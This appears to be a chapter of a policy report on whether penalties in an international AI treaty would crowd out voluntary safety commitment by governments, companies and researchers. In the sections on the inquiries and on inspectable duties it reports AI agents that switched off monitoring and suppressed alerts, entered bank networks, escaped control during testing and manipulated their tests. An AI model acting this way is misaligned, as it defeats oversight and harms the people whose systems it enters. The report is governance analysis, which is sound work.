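Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It therefore separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it thought the whole industry should take together.

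Crowding out cannot explain this retreat, since no treaty penalty existed and no government had threatened to punish Anthropic for continuing to train. Competition reduced the commitment directly. Anyone who later measures a treaty's effect will need to account for competition. Suppose that 70 companies run a safety test today and that competition alone would reduce the number to 50 within three years. If a treaty takes effect and 60 companies are running the test after three years, a before-and-after comparison would show a drop of ten, even though ten more companies are running the test than would have without the treaty.

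Anthropic's stated reason also resembles the fear of being the only one to cooperate, which held players back in Shinada and Yamagishi's experiment. If Anthropic meant what it said, a treaty that restrained its rivals would remove its objection to pausing. A sceptic can reply that a company that never intended to pause would give the same reason. The two explanations predict different behaviour only if the rivals are restrained. Meanwhile, Anthropic has continued to make promises on its own. In September 2026 it pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. That may be embarrassing or inconvenient, but it does not give rivals a lead as a long pause would.

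### A race between developers who care only about winning

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of the kind of competition that Anthropic describes. Two developers race to finish an AI system, which takes 100 steps in the main example. In each round a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost 1 unit and limit it to one step, or skips them and moves 1.5 steps. The developers share a market worth 4 units a round, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000 units, which they split if they tie. A developer that skips precautions risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

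The table shows a developer's average payoff per round at three levels of risk, calculated from these figures using the model's formulas. "Careful" means taking precautions and "reckless" means skipping them.

| Risk of disaster | Both careful | Both reckless | Careful against a reckless rival | Reckless against a careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 69.3 | 0.6 | 137.2 |
| 50% | 51 | 38.5 | 0.6 | 76.2 |
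| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 0.6 | 15.2 |

At a risk of 50 percent, each developer does better by being reckless whatever the other does. Both therefore end up reckless and earn 38.5 each, although they would earn 51 each if both were careful. With these figures, the conflict exists only when the risk is between roughly 33 and 78 percent, so a regulator has something to fix only in that range. Above it, the danger is great enough that developers tend to settle on being careful without any rules.

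Below the band, two reckless developers do better than two careful ones. A 10 percent chance of disaster slightly reduces their average prize, but they reach it in two thirds of the time careful developers take. Because payoffs in the model are per round, finishing sooner raises their payoff.

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs. The developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more, rather than reasoning out their choices, and occasionally try another at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how much of the time the population spends on each strategy.

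Rivals or an outside institution could punish every reckless developer by slowing it down. The strictest penalty takes away a full step per round, which leaves a reckless developer moving half a step and falling behind a careful one. In the middle band of risk, this benefits everyone by making developers careful. At a risk of 10 percent it also makes them careful, but each then earns 51 when 69.3 was possible. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing recklessness only in the middle band, but nobody knows the risk of a new technology beforehand.

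Their alternative is to let developers choose whether to promise. Before the race, two developers can agree to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and nobody who refuses can be punished for recklessness. This creates five strategies:

- Punishers promise, keep their word if the other developer promises too, and pay to slow down a partner who cheats.
- Quiet partners promise and keep their word in the same way, but leave the punishing to others.
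- Cheats promise and then skip precautions.
- Open risk-takers refuse to promise and skip precautions.
- Loners refuse to promise but take precautions anyway.

Punishers and quiet partners both skip precautions when the other developer refuses to promise.

When the risk is low, open risk-takers dominate. They broke no promise, so they face no penalty, and the over-regulation disappears. In the lower part of the middle band, punishers dominate. Two punishers who meet each earn about 51, minus a small cost of making the agreement. A punisher facing an open risk-taker also skips precautions, so both earn 38.5 when the risk is 50 percent. The open risk-taker never gets the 76.2 it would earn by racing against a careful rival, so it has no advantage. When the risk is high, loners dominate.

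The outcome is much the same if an institution, rather than the partner, punishes broken promises. It is worse when punishing slows the punisher as much as the promise-breaker, because some promise-breakers then survive.

Developers in this model copy successful strategies, so they have no internalized commitment to safety for a penalty to weaken. When risk is low, the strict penalty does harm by preventing useful progress. The model is therefore evidence about over-regulation, but not for or against crowding out.

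Two assumptions limit what Han and colleagues' model implies about over-regulation. First, it assumes that a disaster wipes out a reckless developer's own gains but harms no one outside the race. If disasters also hurt the public, skipping precautions would be worth the risk less often, and strict penalties would do less damage. Second, the promises in the model are voluntary only at the start. Once two developers have agreed, somebody can punish a breach, whereas nobody could punish Anthropic for breaking its promise to pause. Anthropic's revised policy is closer to the punisher's strategy in the model, which is to be careful as long as the rival is. That strategy works well between two developers, but Han and colleagues leave agreements among larger groups to future work. In an industry with half a dozen leading companies, one refusal might release all the others.

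Members of the group have since modelled other versions of the race. In 2022 Theodor Cimpeanu, Han and others found that private and common interests conflict less when some developers have far more connections and influence than others, and that a regulator might then need to act on only a few of them. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and Han modelled private inspectors whom governments pay to check AI companies. They warned against paying inspectors only for catching violations, because companies would learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard the inspectors were looking. Like the earlier models, these represent incentives but not beliefs.

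### What developers and researchers want

In *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) use self-determination theory to consider what leads AI developers to explain and justify their decisions before anyone asks, for example by documenting them unprompted. They propose that rewards make developers feel more competent and more in control of their own work, that sanctions do the reverse, and that developers with more intrinsic motivation will account for their decisions more readily. If they are right, a company that threatens its engineers will get the records it demands but fewer voluntary ones.

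The paper tests none of these propositions. Nguyen and colleagues planned an experiment in which AI developers would respond to scenarios with and without rewards and sanctions, and the support they cite comes from general psychology. The reward they prefer is a bounty, which pays people for finding faults such as bias in an AI system. This is an awkward choice because people expect the money in advance, and rewards of that kind did harm in the 1999 review by Deci, Koestner and Ryan.

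The theory also fits a treaty imperfectly. Psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" to mean enjoyment of an activity, but few engineers enjoy writing documentation, and those who write it unprompted probably feel that they ought to. An engineer also experiences a sanction from her manager differently from a fine on her employer, which she may even welcome. An experiment could vary who pays the penalty and whether anyone blames the engineer personally.

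A few sources suggest considerable commitment to safety among laboratory staff. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts, some of them from leading AI companies, which safety practices these companies should adopt, and 51 replied. Nearly all agreed with testing models for dangerous abilities and with third-party audits, and respondents from the companies agreed more strongly with the proposed practices than academics or campaigners did. The sample is small, and it is easy to agree with a statement.

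Signing a public letter is a little riskier. After the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of the top AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a call to slow the most advanced development so that safety work could catch up. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a blog post by thezvi, reports that Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of all staff at the leading laboratories. By that estimate, about nine in ten did not sign, though some of them may have agreed with the letter and feared for their jobs.

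The signatories asked the US government to set the pace. If they are like Tyran and Feld's students, who complied better under a fine they had voted for, the most committed employees may be the least likely to lose their commitment under a treaty, at least while the treaty resembles what they asked for.

Their commitment may still not affect the company's decisions. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that all three called the company's reasons pretexts. Korbak said a manager had told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information more than once, that this went beyond their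 work with an outside group, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees cannot see the evidence either.

### The inquiries as a test

Since the summer of 2026 AI companies have faced something closer to a threat of punishment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating them, and its inquiry became public on 30 September, one day after six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards,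 according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over AI agents that had entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). The European Commission has sent the companies several rounds of questions, and the US Senate and the Australian parliament have opened inquiries.

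If the threat of punishment crowds out commitment, companies facing that threat should disclose less voluntarily. OpenAI, at least, disclosed more through November. On 25 September it revealed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research suggesting that more capable models are harder to supervise. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the inquiries into the company and its disclosures as increasing together.

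This counts against the idea that companies stop disclosing incidents as soon as an investigation begins. It does not show that they became more open, because the number of incidents they knew about was also rising. In late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Suppose a company knows of ten incidents in July and has described five of them, and by November knows of 200 and has described 20. Its disclosures have quadrupled, but the share it has disclosed has fallen from half to a tenth. The incidents also caused both the inquiries and the disclosures, so the two would have grown together even if neither had affected the other.

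Companies may treat investigators' requests differently from voluntary publication. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state also says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has examined these claims. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and pointed to its own technical reports and independent ones.

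A company may well publish freely but answer subpoenas grudgingly, because it chooses what goes into a blog post, whereas a prosecutor can use subpoenaed documents in court. As with the Danish air traffic controllers, guarded answers to an investigator are therefore poor evidence that a company has stopped caring about safety, although they deprive outsiders of information in the same way.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that AI companies do report incidents to the EU's AI Office, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. If a company has not noticed an incident, its failure to report it is not evidence about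 its willingness to report. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation, but Virkkunen spoke of investigations only as a possible next step.

Some late disclosure also came before the legal pressure that might seem to explain it. News of the Australian breach was public by 23 September, and OpenAI had waited a month to tell the government, so it must have discovered the breach by about late August, before the California and FTC subpoenas.

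The clearest case of a commitment that shrank during the inquiries concerns outside evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge of access equal to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilot projects with four organizations:

| Organization | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and questions |
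| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI agreed not to withhold evidence merely because it is unfavourable. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to and can restrict what supporting evidence Apollo publishes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators,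 but says their access is nothing like an employee's. He adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI presented the pilots as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, and thezvi notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, larger promise. This looks a little like the game in which agents gave only the minimum once a principal had set one, although the Accord carries no penalties. Balesni also says that in his last week at OpenAI, auditors were already negotiating for small improvements in access that fell far short of the promise. That was before the FTC's subpoenas and California's lawsuit. Worries about trade secrets and security could explain the limits, and OpenAI describes the pilots as a first phase.

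The lawsuit gives OpenAI a new reason for caution, because the attorney general cites the company's own October report on disabled monitoring as evidence against it. If legal pressure makes OpenAI more guarded about disclosure, the change should be easiest to see after 16 November. The two weeks after that date are too short a period to judge from, but OpenAI did release more data about its models during them, which thezvi called an excellent sign.

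A better test would record when the company discovered each incident, when it told the victim and when it told the public. Longer gaps after the inquiries began would suggest that legal pressure was making companies more guarded. Interviews with the staff who handled the incidents could show whether they had come to care less or had only started consulting lawyers first.

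## How penalties in an AI treaty would act on governments, companies and researchers

As of early December 2026, no treaty lets governments punish one another for allowing a company to train a dangerous AI model, and no international body can order the training to stop. The officials now investigating AI companies all act under national, state or EU law. The effect of treaty penalties therefore has to be judged from existing law, draft treaties and current proposals.

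### What exists in December 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, binds the governments that ratify it. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and relies on monitoring instead of penalties. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes several meetings, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July. The Dialogue has no enforcement powers.

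Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did set up a dialogue about risks and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but neither arrangement includes a penalty. In mid-November they were still developing the channel and also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

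The White House Accord of September is voluntary too. Its signatories wrote that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, but the only thing they said they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards, as a former US government negotiator points out in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Congress has passed none of the bills that would require audits and incident reports, so binding American rules come mainly from states such as California (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). The Democrats won large majorities in November, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects a strong bill to struggle because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

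The EU has the largest fines written specifically for general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off its newest models after the US Commerce Department applied export controls to them on national security grounds, using a law written for other purposes. The department lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

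### What draft treaties would add

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The proposed treaty would ban training any model with more than a fixed amount of compute (calculation by computer chips). It protects whistleblowers but leaves most enforcement to an international agency that the members would still have to negotiate.

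The harshest clauses are in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Members may not build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and must stop anyone on their territory from building it. If any country, member or not, tries to build it, members would normally begin with trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the computers involved. A government that did this would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop.

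*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) makes a milder proposal. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

All three drafts aim to stop dangerous work, and none relies mainly on fines, so a developer could not easily treat the penalties as a fee for continuing. Most of the dozen or so other proposals are much narrower. David Manheim's *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* compares them to the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear tests on one continent and did nothing about the arms race elsewhere.

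### One penalty at three levels

Suppose a treaty requires developers to test large models for dangerous abilities and to report serious accidents, and a company in one member country hides an accident. The other members stop selling AI chips to that country until inspectors confirm that the company has halted its training run. The embargo affects the country's government, the company and its safety researchers, and could crowd out different motives in each.

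The government may have joined because its ministers believed that an uncontrolled AI system could kill their own citizens. Aaron Scher, who works on treaty proposals, argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that this makes AI unlike nuclear weapons, because a bomb gives its owner an advantage over rivals, while a superintelligence with the wrong goals would also kill the people who built it. Feldman expects penalties to do little harm to beliefs about facts, such as the ministers' belief about this danger, and an embargo gives a minister no reason to think that the danger is smaller.

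Penalties can more easily displace the government's wish to be known as responsible. Before the embargo, other governments would have given it credit for supervising its companies strictly. Now they may conclude that it is strict because it needs chips, so it has one less reason to do more than the treaty requires. The loss is probably small, because few governments seem to be earning much credit for responsibility yet, and the American president opposes binding rules. The greater danger is that penalties provoke defiance. Poland stopped logging a forest when it faced a fine but fought for years over control of its courts. A government that sees AI as central to its economy and its army would probably resist as Poland did over its courts.

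At the company, the reputational motive is again the one most at risk. Managers who voluntarily disclosed accidents could expect some credit for candour. Under the embargo, the public may assume that they are only protecting their chip supply, and managers may then do only the minimum, as laboratory subjects often did when a principal set one. This loss is fairly likely, mainly in work that goes beyond what the treaty requires.

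But the treaty would also ease the competition that Anthropic blamed when it dropped its promise to pause. For conduct that inspectors can check, this gain probably outweighs the reputational loss.

Anthropic has already kept a commitment despite a heavy penalty. In February 2026 the US Department of War threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" unless it dropped its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and the department carried out the threat within 24 hours, according to Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. However, Anthropic's safeguards looked more like a matter of principle because it was punished for keeping them. A treaty would punish companies that lacked safeguards, which would make having them look less like a matter of principle.

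Safety researchers don't face the penalties themselves. They learned their standards in their professional training and from watching models misbehave, so they are less likely than governments or companies to stop caring about safety. They may even welcome the embargo, because they can now warn their managers about the consequences of hiding an accident.

The researcher is also the easiest of the three to silence. If the evidence for the embargo comes from reports like hers, speaking up could end her colleagues' project and make her look disloyal to her country. Company lawyers may ask her to raise doubts by phone instead of in writing. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may already have made their former colleagues more cautious. Without protection for reports, researchers are more likely to fall silent than governments or companies are to lose commitment. Her silence would not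 mean that she had stopped caring, since Danish air traffic controllers began to report hundreds of incidents as soon as the law protected them.

### Duties that inspectors can count and duties that rest on care

Compute limits are the easiest duty for outsiders to check. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new models and make only chips that run approved ones. They concede that training a small model on a single computer may go unnoticed. But to go well beyond today's best models, a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that they were doing something else.

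Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar case in a 2026 article for the magazine *Persuasion*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs. Training data centres use as much power as small cities, and satellites can see them. He fears that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. The research group thinks a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

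As long as inspectors can count chips, crowding out is manageable, because treaty members can raise the penalty until it outweighs any loss of companies' voluntary commitment.

A larger penalty can't fix the same loss when the duty is to look for unexpected dangers, because nobody can fine an engineer for failing to run a test that nobody had thought of. A penalty may even make things worse without anyone noticing. Suppose a company's staff notice 200 odd events in a year, ten of them serious. Before the treaty, they write up six of the serious ones and 114 of the others. Once the treaty punishes any failure to report a serious event, they report all ten, but they also worry that anything in writing could become evidence, so they write up only 80 of the others. The treaty's statistics show reports of serious events rising from six to ten, but not the fall in total written warnings from 120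 to 90.

Existing law already leaves much incident reporting to companies' goodwill. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* shows that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits general-purpose models badly, so a company might have no duty to report a model breakout that did no physical damage. The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, but other kinds of near misses may still fall outside them.

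Many proposed treaty rules combine the two kinds of duty. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) wants governments to agree in advance on warning signs that would make developers slow down or pause. One is an unusual rise in chip use, which outsiders can measure. Another is AI systems making increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, which outsiders will rarely see unless someone inside the company looks for them and reports them. A company that reports such attempts would then have to slow down or pause its own work. Relying on companies' own reports of these signs therefore gives them a reason not to look, whether or not penalties crowd out voluntary commitment.

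### The EU's maximum fine as a price

Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models are the closest existing equivalent to a treaty fine, and they are small enough to look like a price. The maximum, 3% of a year's revenue, is about 11 days' revenue. If the Commission catches half of all violations, the expected fine is at most about five and a half days' revenue. Fines are smaller relative to current revenue for a fast-growing company, because the Commission bases them on the previous financial year. If revenue has tripled since then, the maximum is under four days' current revenue, even if the Commission catches every violation.

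Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company would gain by breaking the rules. Suppose it skips a required test and releases a better model a month before its rivals, which raises its revenue by 10 percent for a year. If it keeps half of the extra revenue after paying for chips and power, the month's lead is worth about 18 days' revenue, more than three times the expected fine. If the lead raises revenue by only 2 percent, it is worth less than four days' revenue, which is less than the expected fine, so the fine deters. With even odds of detection, the gain equals the expected fine when the lead raises revenue by 3 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows what a month's lead is worth.

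The fine that would make a violation unprofitable equals the gain, in days of revenue, divided by 365 and by the chance of detection.

| Value of the violation | Fine needed if detection is certain | Fine needed if detection is even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days' revenue | 1.4% of yearly revenue | 2.7% |
| 11 days' revenue | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 30 days' revenue | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| 90 days' revenue | 24.7% | 49.3% |

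Companies sometimes give up comparable sums without a fine. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, in a post quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Hot Air thinks he wants rules that favour his own company. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model will raise revenue by a quarter and that Anthropic will keep half of the extra. A six-week delay then cost it about five days' revenue, almost the same as the expected EU fine at even odds. If a fine of that size entirely displaced the motive for such delays, the regulator would gain nothing, because it would have replaced one reason to delay with another of equal strength. Part of the motive may have been to protect Anthropic itself, and a fine would be less likely to displace that part.

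EU law reduces the danger that companies will see the fine as a price, because a company that pays must still comply and the Commission can take its model off the market. If a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it 73 days' revenue, almost seven times the maximum fine, not counting any savings on computing. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), LaForge and Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits. A company could still treat exclusion as a price by leaving those markets and continuing to train elsewhere.

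A company can pay a fine and keep training, but a halt order removes that option if the government where the company trains enforces it. The penalty also grows with the company's gain, since a month's halt cancels a month's lead, whatever that lead is worth. However, people may resent a halt more than a fine, and managers who lose a project to an order they think arbitrary may obey it and do nothing beyond what it requires.

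### When to introduce the penalties

Goodman and Jinks argue that a penalty's effect on other motives depends partly on when outsiders apply it. An early penalty has little commitment to displace, but it is more likely to provoke a backlash from people who do not yet accept the norm. Backlash is less likely once most of the people affected agree with the norm, but by then there is more commitment to damage.

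A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let v be commitment on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose that a penalty displaces a fraction k of it, and that backlash costs b when nobody is committed and shrinks steadily to nothing when everyone is. The total loss is

kv + b(1 − v/10).

Waiting is better whenever k is smaller than b/10. If b is 4 and k is 0.2, for example, the loss is 3.6 when commitment is 2 and 2.4 when it is 8, so it is better to wait. If k is 0.6, the loss is 4.4 when commitment is 2 and 5.6 when it is 8, so it is better to act early. Nobody has measured b or k for governments or AI companies.

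The model assumes that commitment grows over time, but in AI it may not. Companies have been scaling back their promises under competition, and some of the people most worried about safety have left. Monitoring may also become harder as training becomes more efficient. A government that delays penalties to let commitment build up may end up with less commitment and less power to inspect.

Governments could avoid part of the dilemma by agreeing on penalties early and applying them later. The EU did this for general-purpose AI models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for another year, which gave both sides time to work out what the rules meant. A treaty could similarly delay penalties for breaking its testing and reporting rules. A long delay would be a mistake for compute limits, because there is little voluntary commitment for a penalty to weaken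 and companies could use the time to finish large training runs.

### The current proposals

Critics and supporters of the White House Accord disagree about whether voluntary promises are a useful start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves questions unanswered. A critic writing for Homeland Security Newswire finds nothing in it that legally compels the companies to do anything or changes their commercial reasons to keep testing more powerful models. The critic is a negotiator who used to work for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

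The Accord carries no penalties, yet OpenAI gave its outside evaluators much less access than it had promised. The Accord's supporters would therefore have a weak case, so far, if they argued that a penalty would crowd out the companies' voluntary commitment.

Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, assumes that the United States and China will never trust each other. Restraint makes sense for each only if it is confident that the other is also restrained, so she wants cheating to be detectable and penalties heavy enough to make complying the better choice. If the two governments comply only out of self-interest, penalties have no voluntary commitment to crowd out. Her argument works less well between a company and its staff than between governments, because inside a company the treaty would still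 depend on people who look for trouble without being told to.

Martin and Kelly (2026) defend a similar premise in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that rules can limit how companies develop and release advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If this is true of most of the process, governments can accept some crowding out, because auditors would notice when a company did less. But it is hard to say how much of the important work leaves evidence that auditors could check.

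The international lawyers Harold Koh and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that company leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh has long held that governments come to obey international law by interacting with others, interpreting the rules together and gradually making them part of their own law. During the pandemic, he and other experts, frustrated by stalled negotiations, drafted statements on how existing law applies to cyberattacks on hospitals, elections and infrastructure. More than 100 specialists signed each one, and the group plans to turn to AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. This approach relies on persuasion and acculturation, so it involves no penalty that could crowd out voluntary commitment. It may give governments a shared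 idea of what is wrong before anyone threatens to punish it, which would reduce the backlash in the model above, but it would not by itself stop a company from racing.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, wants the public to agree that anyone who breaks a safety agreement should lose more than they gained. The future AI system itself would impose the penalty. If it shared human values and knew about the agreement, he argues, it would refuse to reward the people who built it by cheating, or would punish them. A developer who expected this would have less reason to cheat. He grants that a system with other values would have no reason to do this, but adds that a developer would be foolish to build such a system anyway.

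The proposal has the advantage of needing no inspectors, but it deters developers only if they believe they will be punished by an AI system that does not exist yet and that they hope to control. Developers who are confident enough to cheat will probably also be confident that their system will take their side. The principle that cheats should lose more than they gain is sounder when governments apply it. In the table, if inspectors catch half of the cheats, a violation worth 30 days' revenue needs a fine of more than 16 percent of yearly revenue. A government that adopted the principle without raising the odds of detection would need penalties large enough to bankrupt some companies, and might then hesitate to impose them.

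### Design options

Governments that want both enforcement and candour could protect the people who report accidents. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, recommends doing this soon, so that employees can tell the appropriate offices about risks without fear of retaliation. Connecticut has adopted such protections for AI companies, and Wiblin sees signs that they could win enough votes in Congress to survive a veto. Experience in aviation suggests that the body that receives reports should not be the one that punishes, and that the protection should not cover deliberate violations. A treaty could let an international office receive reports directly and forbid members to use a report as evidence against its author, while still letting inspectors find the same facts in other ways.

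Protecting companies that report dangers has a limit, because some reports should stop a training run at once, and a stop costs the company money even if nobody calls it a punishment. One remedy would be to pause every company training a similar model, so that the one that reported the danger did not lose its place. Companies would then have less reason to hide dangers, but one that had fallen behind could report a doubtful danger to hold back the leader. Evaluators from outside the companies would therefore have to confirm the danger quickly.

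A treaty could also escalate penalties in steps, from a private warning to exclusion. The draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book does this for states by normally requiring sanctions before any attack. Its exception for emergencies is necessary because a dangerous model could finish training in three weeks, before a government had gone through the earlier steps. Gradual escalation suits late reports, weak security and poor testing, but the first response to a forbidden training run has to be to stop it.

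Peer review is harder to transfer to AI. Unlike the American nuclear operators who inspect each other's plants, AI companies do not share the cost of each other's accidents, and an engineer inspecting a rival could take home valuable ideas. A treaty could allow companies to train large models only if they share liability for accidents, as reactor operators do, which would give each company a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

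Reviews among governments face fewer obstacles. In the Financial Action Task Force, officials from member countries examine each other's laws on money laundering, and countries with serious gaps go on a public list that makes foreign banks wary. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries passed the required laws faster than others. Critics say some governments pass the laws without applying them, or use them against charities. This suggests that peer pressure backed by a market penalty can get governments to pass AI laws and set up agencies, but that reviewers need to see how inspectors do their work to know whether anything else has changed.

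Stating the reasons for a penalty is the easiest option, but governments have already done it badly. When the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models in June, it cited national security, but observers disagreed about the real cause. Some thought it was that researchers had tricked a new model into dangerous hacking, and others thought it was revenge for the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* concludes that we may never know. Companies can learn from a penalty like that to stay on good terms with the government, but not which conduct is dangerous. In the French day-care scheme, by contrast, the town explained to parents how lateness affected the staff.

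The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* suggests two safeguards for national law that would also suit a treaty. Legislators should define the danger that justifies a shutdown as clearly as possible, and the government should have to defend the order before a judge. As an example of a clear definition, it cites an Anthropic draft that sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies can learn from such a high threshold what the community most fears, but if it is the only rule whose reasons are clear, they may assume that everything below it is tolerable. Giving reasons can also reveal intelligence sources or a weakness that others could exploit, so a treaty might let a government explain itself to the other members at once and to the public later. The longer the government waits, the more time companies and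 their staff have to settle on their own explanation.
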